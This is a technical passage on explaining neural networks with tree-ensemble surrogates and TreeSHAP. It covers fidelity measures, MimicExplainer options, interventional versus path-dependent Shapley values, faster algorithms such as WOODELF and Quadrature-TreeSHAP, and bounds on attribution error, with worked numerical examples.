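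$$\sum_l \bigl(P(l) + Q(l)\bigr)\,\bigl|\bar f_P(l) - \bar f_Q(l)\bigr|$$

where $P(l)$ and $Q(l)$ are the shares of each dataset that reach the leaf, and $\bar f_P(l)$ and $\bar f_Q(l)$ are the network's average predictions there. On a diabetes dataset, where the average prediction rose by 0.083, a ten-leaf tree grown in the ordinary way left 73% of the rise unexplained. A tree of the same size grown with the new criterion left 8.1%. The improvement on a home-loan dataset was moderate.

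This criterion does not apply directly to explaining single predictions, where the players are features rather than branches. The closest equivalent for an input surrogate is to train on hybrid inputs, so that the trees minimise error on the inputs that determine the attributions.

### A ready-made implementation: MimicExplainer

Microsoft's MimicExplainer automates most of these steps. It is part of Interpret Community, an open-source Python package that is also available in Azure Machine Learning through Microsoft's *interpret Package*. Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard uses the same combination of a LightGBM surrogate and SHAP's tree explainer.

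The analyst supplies the network, a set of rows called `initialization_examples` and a type of surrogate, which for boosted trees is `LGBMExplainableModel`. Interpret Community's *interpret_community.mimic package* calls the network the teacher and the surrogate the student. Settings such as tree depth go into `explainable_model_args`.

By default, the package augments the data by oversampling the supplied rows to help the surrogate match the network, and `max_num_of_augmentations` limits the increase in data size to a factor of 10. According to the documentation, augmentation is useful when there are fewer rows than columns. An analyst who wants control over the training inputs can turn augmentation off and put real rows and hybrids into `initialization_examples`.

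The package can train either a LightGBM classifier or a LightGBM regressor. It normally chooses a classifier if the network's output has two dimensions and a regressor if it has one. To fit the trees to logits, an analyst can wrap the network in a function that returns a single logit per row and set `is_function` to true.

For surrogates that work in log-odds (another name for logits), the option `shap_values_output` controls the scale of the attributions:

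| Setting | Attributions |
|---|---|
| `default` | The trees' raw output, in log-odds |
| `probability` | Log-odds values scaled approximately to probabilities |
| `teacher_probability` | The same, but scaled with the network's probabilities instead of the surrogate's |

Interpret Community's *interpret_community.mimic.models.lightgbm_model module* describes the conversion as approximate, so the probability settings do not give exact Shapley values for the probability. Using the network's probability may also make the attributions look consistent with the network's prediction even where the trees predicted something different. For exact values on the probability scale, it is safer to fit a regressor to the probabilities and leave the output on `default`.

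If the analyst calls `explain_global` without `evaluation_examples`, the package returns LightGBM's own feature importances, not Shapley values. With evaluation rows, it aggregates the local attributions instead. The package has no documented argument for background data. To compute interventional values against chosen background rows, the analyst can retrieve the fitted LightGBM model through the surrogate's `model` property and run TreeSHAP on it separately. The surrogate's `predict` method returns the outputs needed to measure fidelity.

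### Reporting fidelity

Two numbers are enough for a first summary. For test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, network $f$ and surrogate $g$,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\bigl(f(x_j) - g(x_j)\bigr)^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \bigl(f(x_j) - g(x_j)\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \bigl(f(x_j) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the network's average output on those inputs. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is in the units of the attributions, so the analyst can compare the two directly. If it is 0.05, an attribution of 0.02 deserves little confidence. R² compares the error with the spread of the network's outputs. Both should be on the scale that the explanation uses, since trees that fit the logits well may fit the probabilities badly, and the reverse.

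R² can mislead when the spread of the network's outputs differs between groups of patients. Suppose the RMSE is 0.05 in every group. Across all patients, the network's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.30, which gives an R² of 0.97. Among healthy young patients, the standard deviation is only 0.06, and R² falls to 0.31. The trees are equally accurate for the young patients, but they explain little of the variation in the network's outputs within that group.

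Averages can also hide regions where the fit is poor, and Burger measured this effect in the main experiment. Burger trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then chose 50 locations where its output was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each location, Burger fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs on 3,000 random points and tested it on 4,500 others, grouped by distance $d$ from the location.

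| Region | Share of test points | Brier score | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner ($d$ < 0.3) | 4.3% | 0.2025 | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| Middle (0.3 ≤ $d$ < 0.7) | 17.4% | 0.1168 | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Outer ($d$ ≥ 0.7) | 78.3% | 0.0589 | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.0753 | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The Brier score here is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's class label. Squared disagreement uses the network's probability instead. Target-Model Skill compares that disagreement with the disagreement of a simple reference model $r$:

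$$\text{TMS} = 1 - \frac{D(g, f)}{D(r, f)}$$

where $D$ is the mean squared difference on the chosen inputs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does no better than the reference scores 0. Burger's reference was a constant, the network's average output on the fitting points, which makes the score close to an R².

By every measure, the surrogates fitted worst near the decision boundary, at the points they were supposed to explain. This barely affected the overall figure because only 4.3% of the test points were in the inner region, near the boundary. Training on probabilities instead of labels made almost no difference (0.1093 against 0.1094 in the inner region). This is not a reason to prefer labels, because the main limit was probably the form of the surrogate. Logistic regression can produce only a straight boundary, and the network's boundary was curved. Boosted trees can follow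 a curve and should do better, but an average over test points would still hide a poor fit in a small region.

For an input surrogate, useful regions include bands of the network's output, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and groups that matter to the people using the explanation, such as children or patients from one hospital. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) similarly computes errors separately for each series. If the surrogate fits one region badly, the analyst can label more rows there or fit a separate surrogate to that region. Poyiadzi and colleagues show that a smaller region allows higher fidelity for the same complexity. With interventional SHAP values, though, the separate surrogate must also fit the background rows and the hybrid rows that combine their features with those of rows in the region.

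Each explanation should also show the network's and the trees' outputs for that case. If the network gives 0.81 and the trees give 0.70, the attributions add up to a prediction the network did not make, even if the average R² is high. In Burger's experiment, the mean absolute gap between the two outputs at the explained points was 0.19.

A high R² is easier to interpret when compared with that of a simple reference model. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) proposes a linearity score, the R² of a linear surrogate fitted to the network. If a linear model reaches 0.95, trees that reach 0.96 have removed only a fifth of its squared error. The error that remains can matter. Eshbaugh found surrogates with high fidelity that failed to reproduce the network's advantage over simpler models in predicting real outcomes, and some were less accurate than linear models trained directly on the data.

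As another check that takes little compute, the analyst can train several surrogates with different random seeds or settings, keep those with similar fidelity and compare their attributions. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compares SHAP values across many kinds of surrogate for one simulation, a Schelling model of segregation, and concludes that most of the explanations described the surrogate more than the simulation. If equally faithful surrogates give different attributions, the fidelity score does not determine the attributions. Agreement is weaker evidence, because surrogates trained on the same rows can share errors.

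### Surrogates on features the network never receives

When a network reads text, an analyst can describe each input with measurements that people understand and fit the trees to those.

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) did this for networks that grade school essays. They trained six DeBERTa language models, one for each combination of three writing prompts and two traits (Expression and Conventions), with about 12,700 essays per prompt. They then computed 61 features of each essay, including sentence length, vocabulary and cohesion, and tried to reproduce the networks' scores from these features alone.

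They compared the fidelity of four approaches before interpreting any SHAP values. Across the six networks, linear regressions on predefined groups of features had R² values of 0.33 to 0.57. Regressions on clusters of correlated features had values of 0.26 to 0.55, and regressions on statistical factors 0.43 to 0.86. Random forests of 100 trees, each at most ten tests deep, had the highest values, 0.81 to 0.95, even though they were evaluated on held-out essays and the regressions were evaluated on the essays used to fit them, which favoured the regressions.

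Hemenway and Wolfe then ran interventional TreeSHAP on the forests, with up to 500 background essays. A measure called cohesion strength ranked first for all six networks. Their order of work is a good example for other studies, but the best of four approaches may still not be good enough. An R² of 0.81 leaves a typical error of 44% of the standard deviation of the network's scores, and even an R² of 0.95 leaves 22%.

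High fidelity also supports a weaker conclusion here than for tabular data. The DeBERTa models take text as input, not the 61 feature values. An analyst cannot combine cohesion strength from one essay with clause length from another and run the network on the result, because no text corresponds to it. The network therefore has no value function over these features, so the forest's attributions cannot be compared with a direct estimate. Agreement on real essays shows that the features predict the network's scores, but it does not show that the network responds to each feature individually.

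Composite features make this even harder. Cohesion strength, for example, combines vocabulary overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. If a network simply gave longer essays higher scores, a forest could attribute part of that effect to cohesion. TreeSHAP's hybrids can also pair one essay's cohesion strength with another's vocabulary overlap and sentence count, a combination that no essay could have.

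Under the researchers' own mapping of features to the scoring rubric, only 12% to 18% of the importance of the 15 leading features for Conventions matched the rubric's criteria, compared with 90% to 95% for Expression. The networks may be scoring general quality instead of grammar, or the match may be low because the grammar features were crude and a single researcher made the mapping. Hemenway and Wolfe could not tell which explanation was right.

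A further test is to edit the essays and score them again. For example, adding agreement errors to 200 essays would show whether the Conventions networks respond to grammar at all. Because an edit may change several of the 61 features at once, this test can support or undermine the forest's ranking but cannot check each attribution.

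## Computing exact Shapley values for the trees

With 30 features, the Shapley formula requires the model's output on more than a billion coalitions. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, so its output on hybrid inputs takes at most 64 values. TreeSHAP therefore goes through the leaves instead of the coalitions. For each leaf, it computes how often adding a feature moves the input into or out of that leaf.

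### One leaf and one background row

With a single background row, every hybrid input takes each feature either from the explained case or from that row. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give an example with an explained person aged 35, whose sugar is 60 and cholesterol 200, and a background person aged 60, whose sugar is 80 and cholesterol 180. Three tests lead to a leaf with the value 4:

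| Test on the path | Explained person | Background person | Where the hybrid must take the feature from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age below 55 | passes | fails | the explained person |
| Sugar 75 or more | fails | passes | the background person |
| Cholesterol below 210 | passes | passes | either |

A hybrid reaches the leaf if age is present and sugar is missing. If both people failed the same test, no hybrid could reach the leaf. The same would be true if the path tested age twice and the explained person passed only one of those tests while the background person passed only the other.

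In general, a leaf with value $c$ requires $r$ features from the explained case and $l$ features from the background row. All features start out missing and arrive one at a time in a random order. The hybrid enters the leaf when the last of the $r$ features arrives, provided that none of the $l$ features has arrived yet. It leaves when the first of the $l$ features arrives.

One of the $r$ features therefore gets credit for $c$ if it arrives after the other $r-1$ and before all $l$. This happens in $(r-1)!\,l!$ of the $(r+l)!$ orders. One of the $l$ features loses $c$ if it arrives after all $r$ and before the other $l-1$, which happens in $r!\,(l-1)!$ orders. The leaf's contributions are

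$$+c\,\frac{(r-1)!\,l!}{(r+l)!} \ \text{ to each of the } r \text{ features}, \qquad -c\,\frac{r!\,(l-1)!}{(r+l)!} \ \text{ to each of the } l \text{ features},$$

and nothing to the rest. In the example $r = l = 1$, so age receives 2, sugar receives −2 and cholesterol receives 0. The amounts cancel because neither person actually reaches this leaf, only a mixture of the two.

By linearity, the analyst can add these contributions over all leaves and trees and average them over the background rows. The interventional TreeSHAP of Lundberg and colleagues does this in one pass through each tree per background row. It follows the explained case and the background row down the tree together, and explores both branches only when the two rows go different ways at a split on a feature it has not yet assigned to either row. At each leaf it needs only the number of features taken from the explained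 case and the total number assigned. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and $R$ background rows, the running time is proportional to $TLR$. With 300 trees of depth 6 and 100 background rows, that is at most 1.92 million leaf visits per explanation.

Coalition surrogates are an especially simple case because the row of ones and the row of zeros take different branches at every test. For each path, $r$ is therefore the number of features that must be present, and $l$ is the number that must be missing.

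### The path-dependent variant

Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the training counts at the tree's nodes instead of background data. To find the value of a coalition, it works down the tree from the root. When a node tests a feature in the coalition, the algorithm follows the branch that the explained case takes. Otherwise, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighting each branch by its share of the node's training rows.

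Repeating this for every coalition would take exponential time, so the algorithm sends all coalitions down the tree at once. At each node, it records the proportion of coalitions that reach it, separately for each coalition size because the Shapley weights depend on size. The EXTEND step updates these proportions when the path reaches a new feature, and the UNWIND step reverses the update. The algorithm uses UNWIND when a path tests the same feature again and at each leaf, where it removes the features one at a time to find what each contributed.

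A path contains at most $D$ different features, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree. UNWIND takes time proportional to $D$ and runs up to $D$ times at each leaf, so the total is $TLD^2$. Lundberg and colleagues checked their code against direct evaluation of every coalition on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) points out that XGBoost and LightGBM both use this variant. The feature contributions from either library are therefore path-dependent. To get interventional values, an analyst has to pass the trees and a set of background rows to a separate tool, such as the SHAP library.

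### One tree, three value functions

A small tree shows how much the choice matters. It tests $x_1$ first and outputs 2 if $x_1$ is low. If $x_1$ is high it tests $x_2$, and outputs 4 if $x_2$ is low and 10 if $x_2$ is high. The same 100 rows serve as training data and background data:

| Rows | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | low | high | 2 |
| 40 | high | low | 4 |
| 10 | high | high | 10 |

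The average output is 3.6. For an input with both features high, the output is 10, so the attributions must sum to 6.4.

Suppose only $x_1$ is present. The interventional value function keeps $x_1$ high and takes $x_2$ from all 100 rows. $x_2$ is low in 40 of them and high in 60, so the value is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6. The path-dependent variant follows the high branch and then uses the counts at the second test, which only the 50 rows with high $x_1$ reached. $x_2$ is low in 40 of those, so the value is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. The conditional value is the average output of the rows with high $x_1$, which is also 5.2.

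With only $x_2$ present, the interventional function takes $x_1$ from all the rows, half of which have it low, and gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The path-dependent variant splits evenly at the root and also gives 6. The conditional value is the average over the 60 rows in which $x_2$ is high, (50 × 2 + 10 × 10) / 60 = 3.33. The three sets of attributions follow from these values:

| | Interventional | Path-dependent | Conditional |
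|---|---|---|---|
| Value with neither present | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Value with $x_1$ present | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Value with $x_2$ present | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.33 |
| Value with both present | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Attribution of $x_1$** | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.13 |
| **Attribution of $x_2$** | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.27 |

The leaf formula gives the same interventional values. For a background row with $x_1$ low and $x_2$ high, the leaf worth 2 is reached only when $x_1$ comes from the background, and the leaf worth 10 only when it comes from the explained case, so $x_1$ receives −2 + 10 = 8 and $x_2$ receives 0. For a row with $x_1$ high and $x_2$ low, $x_2$ receives −4 + 10 = 6. These two kinds of row make up 50% and 40% of the 100 background rows, so the averages are 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 for $x_1$ and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for $x_2$.

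Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks $x_2$ first and the other two rank $x_1$ first, although the model, the data and the explained input are the same. All three pairs sum to 6.4, so the sum does not show which value function the software used.

The path-dependent column agrees with the conditional column when $x_1$ is present and with the interventional column when $x_2$ is present, so it estimates neither. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that this remains true even for very large datasets. The conditional and interventional functions also differ from each other unless the features are mutually independent, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

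True conditional values, which neither variant of TreeSHAP computes, can give credit to a feature the model never uses. If we add a third feature, $x_3$, that always equals $x_1$ in the data but that the tree never tests, both TreeSHAP variants give it an attribution of 0 and leave the others unchanged. The conditional values, however, become 1.64 for $x_1$, 3.11 for $x_2$ and 1.64 for $x_3$, because knowing $x_3$ is as informative as knowing $x_1$. Adding the unused copy therefore lowers the attribution of $x_1$ and makes $x_2$ the top-ranked feature.

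### Equivalent trees with different explanations

The function in this example could also come from a tree that tests $x_2$ first. The tree then tests $x_1$ and outputs 2 or 4 if $x_2$ is low, and 2 or 10 if $x_2$ is high.

But the training counts are different. With only $x_1$ present, the path-dependent value is now 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6. With only $x_2$ present, it is 3.33, since 50 of the 60 rows on the high branch have $x_1$ low. The path-dependent attributions change from (2.8, 3.6) to (5.33, 1.07), which reverses the ranking of the two features. The interventional attributions are still (4.0, 2.4), because they depend only on the outputs.

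(A training algorithm would not make the split between 2 and 4 in the new tree, because no row has both features low. Replacing it with a single leaf worth 4 gives the same attributions for this input.)

Nadel and Wettenstein trace the problem to the counts. The counts at each test below the root come only from rows that passed the earlier tests, so the weights for a missing feature are conditional on features higher up the path, even if those are missing too. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem and attributes it to an implicit assumption that the features tested are independent of the rest. Liu and colleagues prove that, for some correlated distributions, the path-dependent values do not converge to the interventional ones, however many rows supply the counts. In an example from Filom and colleagues, two trees compute the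 same function and score almost equally well on the criterion used to choose splits in training, but the top-ranked feature differs over a non-negligible part of the data.

This matters more for a surrogate than for a deployed tree model, where the order of the tests is at least part of the model that makes the predictions. A neural network has no such order, and a different random seed could produce surrogate trees with nearly the same outputs but different splits. The training counts also describe the population poorly if the analyst added hybrid inputs to the training set. With 25,000 real rows and 25,000 hybrids, half of the count at the root comes from artificial rows.

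In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) nonetheless choose the path-dependent variant. They cite work arguing that interventional explanations are unreliable because they use unrealistic inputs, which someone could exploit to manipulate the explanation, and they regard path-dependent values as a convenient approximation to conditional ones. In the example above, that approximation is perfect when $x_1$ is present and poor when $x_2$ is present (6.0 against 3.33). The concern about unrealistic inputs is legitimate, but path-dependent values are a weak remedy for a surrogate. An analyst can check interventional values against the network, but not path-dependent ones, because the network has no training counts from which to compute them. For these reasons, interventional TreeSHAP is the better default here.

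The Shapley calculation is therefore exact for a given set of trees, a given value function and, in the interventional case, a given set of background rows. Lundberg and colleagues describe the path-dependent variant's value function as an approximation to the interventional one, but the algorithm as an exact calculation once we accept that function.

### Log-odds or probabilities

TreeSHAP explains the sum of the trees' outputs, which is in log-odds for a boosted classifier or a regressor fitted to logits. There is no simple exact way to convert these attributions to probabilities. TreeSHAP can treat the trees separately because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sum of each model's Shapley values. But the function that turns log-odds into a probability acts on the total, so each tree's contribution to the probability depends on the other trees. Lundberg and colleagues use an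 approximation from DeepSHAP, in which they take one background row at a time and use a multiplier to convert the attributions.

A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose the trees give log-odds of −3 for a background patient with neither cough nor fever, and that cough adds 1 and fever adds 3. The explained patient has both symptoms, so the log-odds rise to 1 and the probability rises from 0.047 to 0.731. Scaling the log-odds attributions in proportion gives 0.171 for cough and 0.513 for fever. The exact Shapley values for the probability are 0.151 and 0.532. Both pairs have the same total and ranking, but the scaled value for cough is 13% too high.

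An analyst who averages log-odds over the background rows and then converts the result to a probability gets the wrong baseline for a probability explanation. If two rows have log-odds of −4 and 0, their average is −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. The correct baseline is the average of their two probabilities, which is 0.26.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that computing exact Shapley values on the probability scale is #P-hard in general, even for logistic regression with independent features. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic formula. The paper shows that for logistic regression, Shapley values are much easier to compute for the odds, $p/(1-p)$, because each feature multiplies the odds by its own factor. But few readers think in odds, and when boosted trees output log-odds, the corresponding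 odds don't split into one factor per feature.

A regressor fitted to the network's probabilities avoids the conversion. It may predict slightly below 0 or above 1 for some inputs, and the attributions then add up to the unclipped prediction.

### How many background rows to use

If the background set is itself the intended comparison group, such as 80 patients without pneumonia, there is no sampling error. More often, the rows are a sample from a larger population, and the attributions vary with the sample. Filom and colleagues note that the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of rows, so using four times as many rows halves the root mean squared error.

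For the tree with outputs 2, 4 and 10, each background row contributes either 8 or 0 to the attribution of $x_1$. The standard error of this attribution is 0.4 with a random sample of 100 rows and 0.04 with 10,000. About one in seven samples of 20 rows would rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, compared with fewer than one in a hundred samples of 100 rows. Real models have many features with similar attributions, so 100 rows may be enough to identify the top feature but not to order the fifth and sixth. Repeating the calculation with another 100 rows shows how stable the order is.

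Nadel and Wettenstein report that the SHAP library supports at most 100 background rows and, if given more, uses the first 100 without warning. If a hospital's file is sorted by admission date, those rows may all come from the same week in winter. The analyst should draw the 100 rows at random, or choose them on purpose, before calling the library. An analyst who saves the rows can then give the same ones to a direct estimator.

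Speed is not a strong reason to use path-dependent values with a background of this size. Nadel and Wettenstein trained 100 trees of depth 6 on a fraud dataset and explained 472,432 predictions. The SHAP library took 151 seconds to compute the path-dependent values. They estimated it would take 10 days to compute interventional values with all 118,108 background rows. The time for interventional values grows in proportion to the number of background rows, so 100 rows would take about 12 minutes for the whole dataset.

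CatBoost, another boosting library, offers a way to avoid choosing background rows. By default it builds symmetric trees, which apply the same test to every node at a given level. Every combination of test results then has its own leaf, and the interventional calculation needs only the share of training rows in each leaf. Filom and colleagues use this to precompute the attributions for every leaf and store them in a table, so explaining a new input only requires looking up one leaf per tree. The background is the whole training set, so this method suits a CatBoost surrogate trained on real rows better than one trained partly on hybrids.

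### Faster algorithms since 2025

WOODELF, the algorithm of Nadel and Wettenstein, makes large background sets practical. A background row affects a leaf's contribution only through the tests that it passes on the path to that leaf. With six tests there are at most 64 patterns of passes and failures, so five million rows reduce to at most 64 counts. WOODELF uses these counts to calculate a contribution for every pattern that an explained case could have, then looks up the pattern of each case. Its running time grows with the number of explained rows plus the number of background rows, whereas the original method's time grows with their product. PLTreeShap achieved the same scaling in 2023, but it is slower.

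Nadel and Wettenstein timed the methods on the fraud data and on a network-intrusion dataset with 2,984,154 explained rows and 4,898,431 background rows. Both models had 100 trees of depth 6. Times marked "est." are estimates because the runs would have taken too long or needed too much memory.

| Task | SHAP library | Best earlier CPU method | WOODELF, CPU | WOODELF, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, fraud | 10 days (est.) | 245 s | 12 s | 10 s |
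| Interventional, intrusion | 8 years (est.) | 44 min | 162 s | 16 s |
| Path-dependent, fraud | 151 s | 16 s | 6 s | 3.3 s |
| Path-dependent, intrusion | 51 min | 373 s | 96 s | 3.3 s |

For path-dependent values on the fraud data, GPUTreeShap was still faster, at 0.9 seconds. WOODELF also has a preparation step whose computation grows as $3^D$, regardless of dataset size. This factor is 729 for trees of depth 6 but about 43 million for depth 16. Older methods may therefore be faster for very deep trees or small datasets.

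An analyst explaining a network through a surrogate can use the whole reference population as the background, which avoids sampling error and the 100-row limit. The FastPD algorithm of Liu and colleagues is also linear in the number of rows. It returns the trees' value for any coalition as well as the attributions, so the analyst could compare individual coalition values with averages from the network.

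Quadrature-TreeSHAP speeds up the path-dependent variant. It uses another way of writing the Shapley value, in which each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ arrives at time $p$, every other feature has already arrived with probability $p$. In the path-dependent calculation, let $w$ be what a leaf contributes when all features are missing, and $q_j$ the factor by which this changes when feature $j$ is present. The leaf then gives feature $i$

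$$w\,(q_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p + p\,q_j)\,dp$$

where the product runs over the other features on the path.

In the tree that tests $x_1$ first, a tenth of the training rows reach the leaf worth 10, so $w = 1$. Half of the rows pass the test on $x_1$, so making $x_1$ present doubles the leaf's contribution. A fifth of those rows pass the test on $x_2$, so making $x_2$ present multiplies the contribution by five. The leaf therefore adds the integral of $1 + 4p$, which is 3, to the Shapley value of $x_1$. The other two leaves add 0.8 and −1, for a total of 2.8, as before.

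The expression inside the integral is a polynomial, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical method, can integrate it exactly from its values at a few fixed points. Eight points are enough for paths with up to 16 different features. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, found that eight points also gave results as accurate as single-precision arithmetic allows on much deeper trees, so they always use eight.

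They compared it with TreeSHAP on 12 XGBoost models. On a CPU, it was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. On a GPU, it was between 1.84 and 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeShap. For 1,000 images of clothing and a model with 10,000 trees of depth 16, the CPU time fell from 51.8 to 5.6 seconds. On the small models, both methods took less than a twentieth of a second, so a typical surrogate of a few hundred shallow trees will benefit little. Speedups were larger for interactions between pairs of features, up to 58 times.

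The CPU code is due to replace TreeSHAP in the XGBoost release after version 3.2.0. Users can keep the same function call. The SHAP library will also speed up, because it calls XGBoost for path-dependent values of XGBoost models. The results still depend on the order of the splits.

The method also reduces rounding error, which can make even "exact" results inaccurate. On a model with very deep trees, Wettenstein and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's attributions stopped adding up correctly beyond a depth of 32, while theirs remained accurate. Numerical error is a more serious problem for Linear TreeShap, a 2022 algorithm with a better theoretical running time than TreeSHAP. Li and colleagues measured errors up to 10<sup>15</sup> times as large as those of their own quadrature method, TreeGrad-Shap. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the prediction minus the baseline will catch many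 such failures. TreeSHAP itself is unlikely to fail this way on surrogates of depth 6 to 10.

QuadraSHAP lets the user set the largest acceptable error in advance. It calculates from the model how many points are sufficient, and if it cannot certify a smaller number, it uses enough points for an exact answer. It covers interventional values as well as path-dependent ones. The same integral gives the leaf formula in the interventional case, since

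$$\int_0^1 p^{\,r-1}(1-p)^{\,l}\,dp = \frac{(r-1)!\,l!}{(r+l)!}.$$

Its largest reported gain is for a survival model with 396,065 features, not for trees. With 30 background patients and a tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup>, it needed 41 to 53 points instead of 198,033, and the GPU time per explanation fell from 311 seconds to 0.36. The largest difference from the full calculation was 1.75 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Paths in a tree rarely test more than a few tens of different features, so the method can save far fewer points. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that, for path-dependent values, their method and Quadrature-TreeSHAP evaluate the same expression at the same points if both use the same number of points.

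For tree surrogates, QuadraSHAP's practical addition is a stated error bound, which covers only the integration, not rounding or the sampling error from a finite background. QuadraSHAP may be more useful to an analyst willing to replace the trees, because it also handles kernel models whose kernel is a product of one term per feature. These models give smooth predictions, while trees give stepped ones. Such a model could serve as the surrogate if it matched the network better than the trees did on held-out rows and hybrids.

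## How surrogate error limits what the attributions show

Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for the tree ensemble. With the same background rows, these differ from the network's Shapley values only because the two models' outputs differ. How much this matters depends on the inputs on which the outputs differ.

### The error is the Shapley value of the residual

Let $r = f - g$ be the residual, where $f$ is the network and $g$ the trees. If both sets of attributions use the same value function, linearity gives

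$$\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g) = \phi_i(r)$$

The right-hand side is the average change in the residual when feature $i$ switches from its background value to its value in the explained case. If the trees are 0.05 too low on every input, that change is zero and every attribution is correct, although the baseline is off by 0.05. If the residual depends only on age, only age's attribution is wrong.

Efficiency holds for the residual too, so the errors have a known total:

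$$\sum_i \phi_i(r) = r(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} r(b)$$

Suppose the network outputs 0.81 for the pneumonia patient and averages 0.19 over the background rows, while the trees output 0.78 and average 0.20. The residual is 0.03 for the patient and −0.01 on average over the background, so the trees' attributions add up to 0.04 less than the network's. Computing this difference takes only one network query for the patient and one for each background row.

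The attributions can be wrong even when their errors sum to zero. For example, if the trees give cough 0.15 too much and age 0.15 too little, the errors cancel. Checking that the attributions add up to the trees' prediction minus their baseline won't detect errors, whether or not they cancel, because the check doesn't involve the network.

*SurrogateSHAP* has to apply the identity twice. Finding the true value of a coalition of contributors would require retraining an image generator without the other contributors' data, so the method fits its trees to an approximation that needs less computation. The attribution error therefore has two parts, one from the difference between the trees and the approximation and one from the difference between the approximation and retraining. Similarly, if an analyst labels the training rows with a compressed copy of a network, the attributions describe only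 the copy, even if the trees match it exactly.

### A limit on the error

The identity also bounds the attribution error. For a randomly drawn case, background row and feature order, let $h^-$ be the hybrid just before feature $i$ is added and $h^+$ the hybrid just after. For each case, the error in feature $i$'s attribution is the average of $r(h^+) - r(h^-)$ over background rows and feature orders.

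1. Averaging over rows and orders cannot increase a root-mean-square (RMS) value. The RMS attribution error over the cases is therefore at most the RMS of $r(h^+) - r(h^-)$.
2. The RMS of a difference is at most the sum of the two RMS values.
3. Let $e$ be the RMS residual over equal numbers of both kinds of hybrid. The two RMS values then sum to at most $2e$.

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\phi_i(r)^2\bigr]} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(h^+)^2\bigr]} + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(h^-)^2\bigr]} \;\le\; 2e$$

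Suppose the network's output has a standard deviation of 1 on these hybrids and the trees reach an R² of 0.95. Then $e = \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$, and the limit is about 0.45.

An error of that size is possible. For example, a network might add 0.45 to the output for smokers, while the trees ignore smoking and add half of that for everyone. If half of the people smoke, the trees' output is 0.22 too low for smokers and 0.22 too high for non-smokers, and R² is still 0.95. When we compare a smoker with a non-smoker, the network's attribution for smoking is 0.45 and the trees' is zero.

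The same limit applies to the gap between two features' attributions. The error in the gap is an average difference between the residual on hybrids that contain the first feature but not the second and the residual on hybrids that contain the second but not the first. With an R² of 0.95, the limit isn't enough to establish which feature ranks higher unless the gap is well above 0.45 standard deviations of the output. Lowering the limit to 0.10 standard deviations would require an R² of 0.9975.

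Most features will have smaller errors than this, because they can't all reach the limit at once. If the RMS residual is $e$ at every coalition size, the KernelSHAP regression gives a limit for all $M$ features together:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(r)^2 \le \Bigl(2H_{M-1} + \frac{4}{M}\Bigr)e^2, \qquad H_{M-1} = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{M-1}$$

This inequality holds on average over the cases. For 30 features the right-hand side is about $8e^2$, so the RMS error across the features is at most $0.52e$, or 0.12 in the example. An error of that size is still too large for ranking features whose attributions differ by a few hundredths.

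The limit depends on how the analyst draws the test hybrids. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar limit using an error measure that counts every coalition equally. Nearly all coalitions of 30 features contain about half of them, so this measure gives almost no weight to the very small and very large coalitions that count heavily in a Shapley value. The resulting limit for 30 features is more than 2,000 times the RMS residual. The analyst can avoid this problem by drawing the coalition size of the test hybrids uniformly, as in the recipe for training hybrids.

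The test hybrids must also come from held-out cases, or $e$ will look too small. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) fitted random forests to a simulator of human physiology and found R² values of 0.949 to 0.9998 on rows that the individual trees had not used. These scores were too high because most of the held-out rows differed from a training row in only one of seven inputs.

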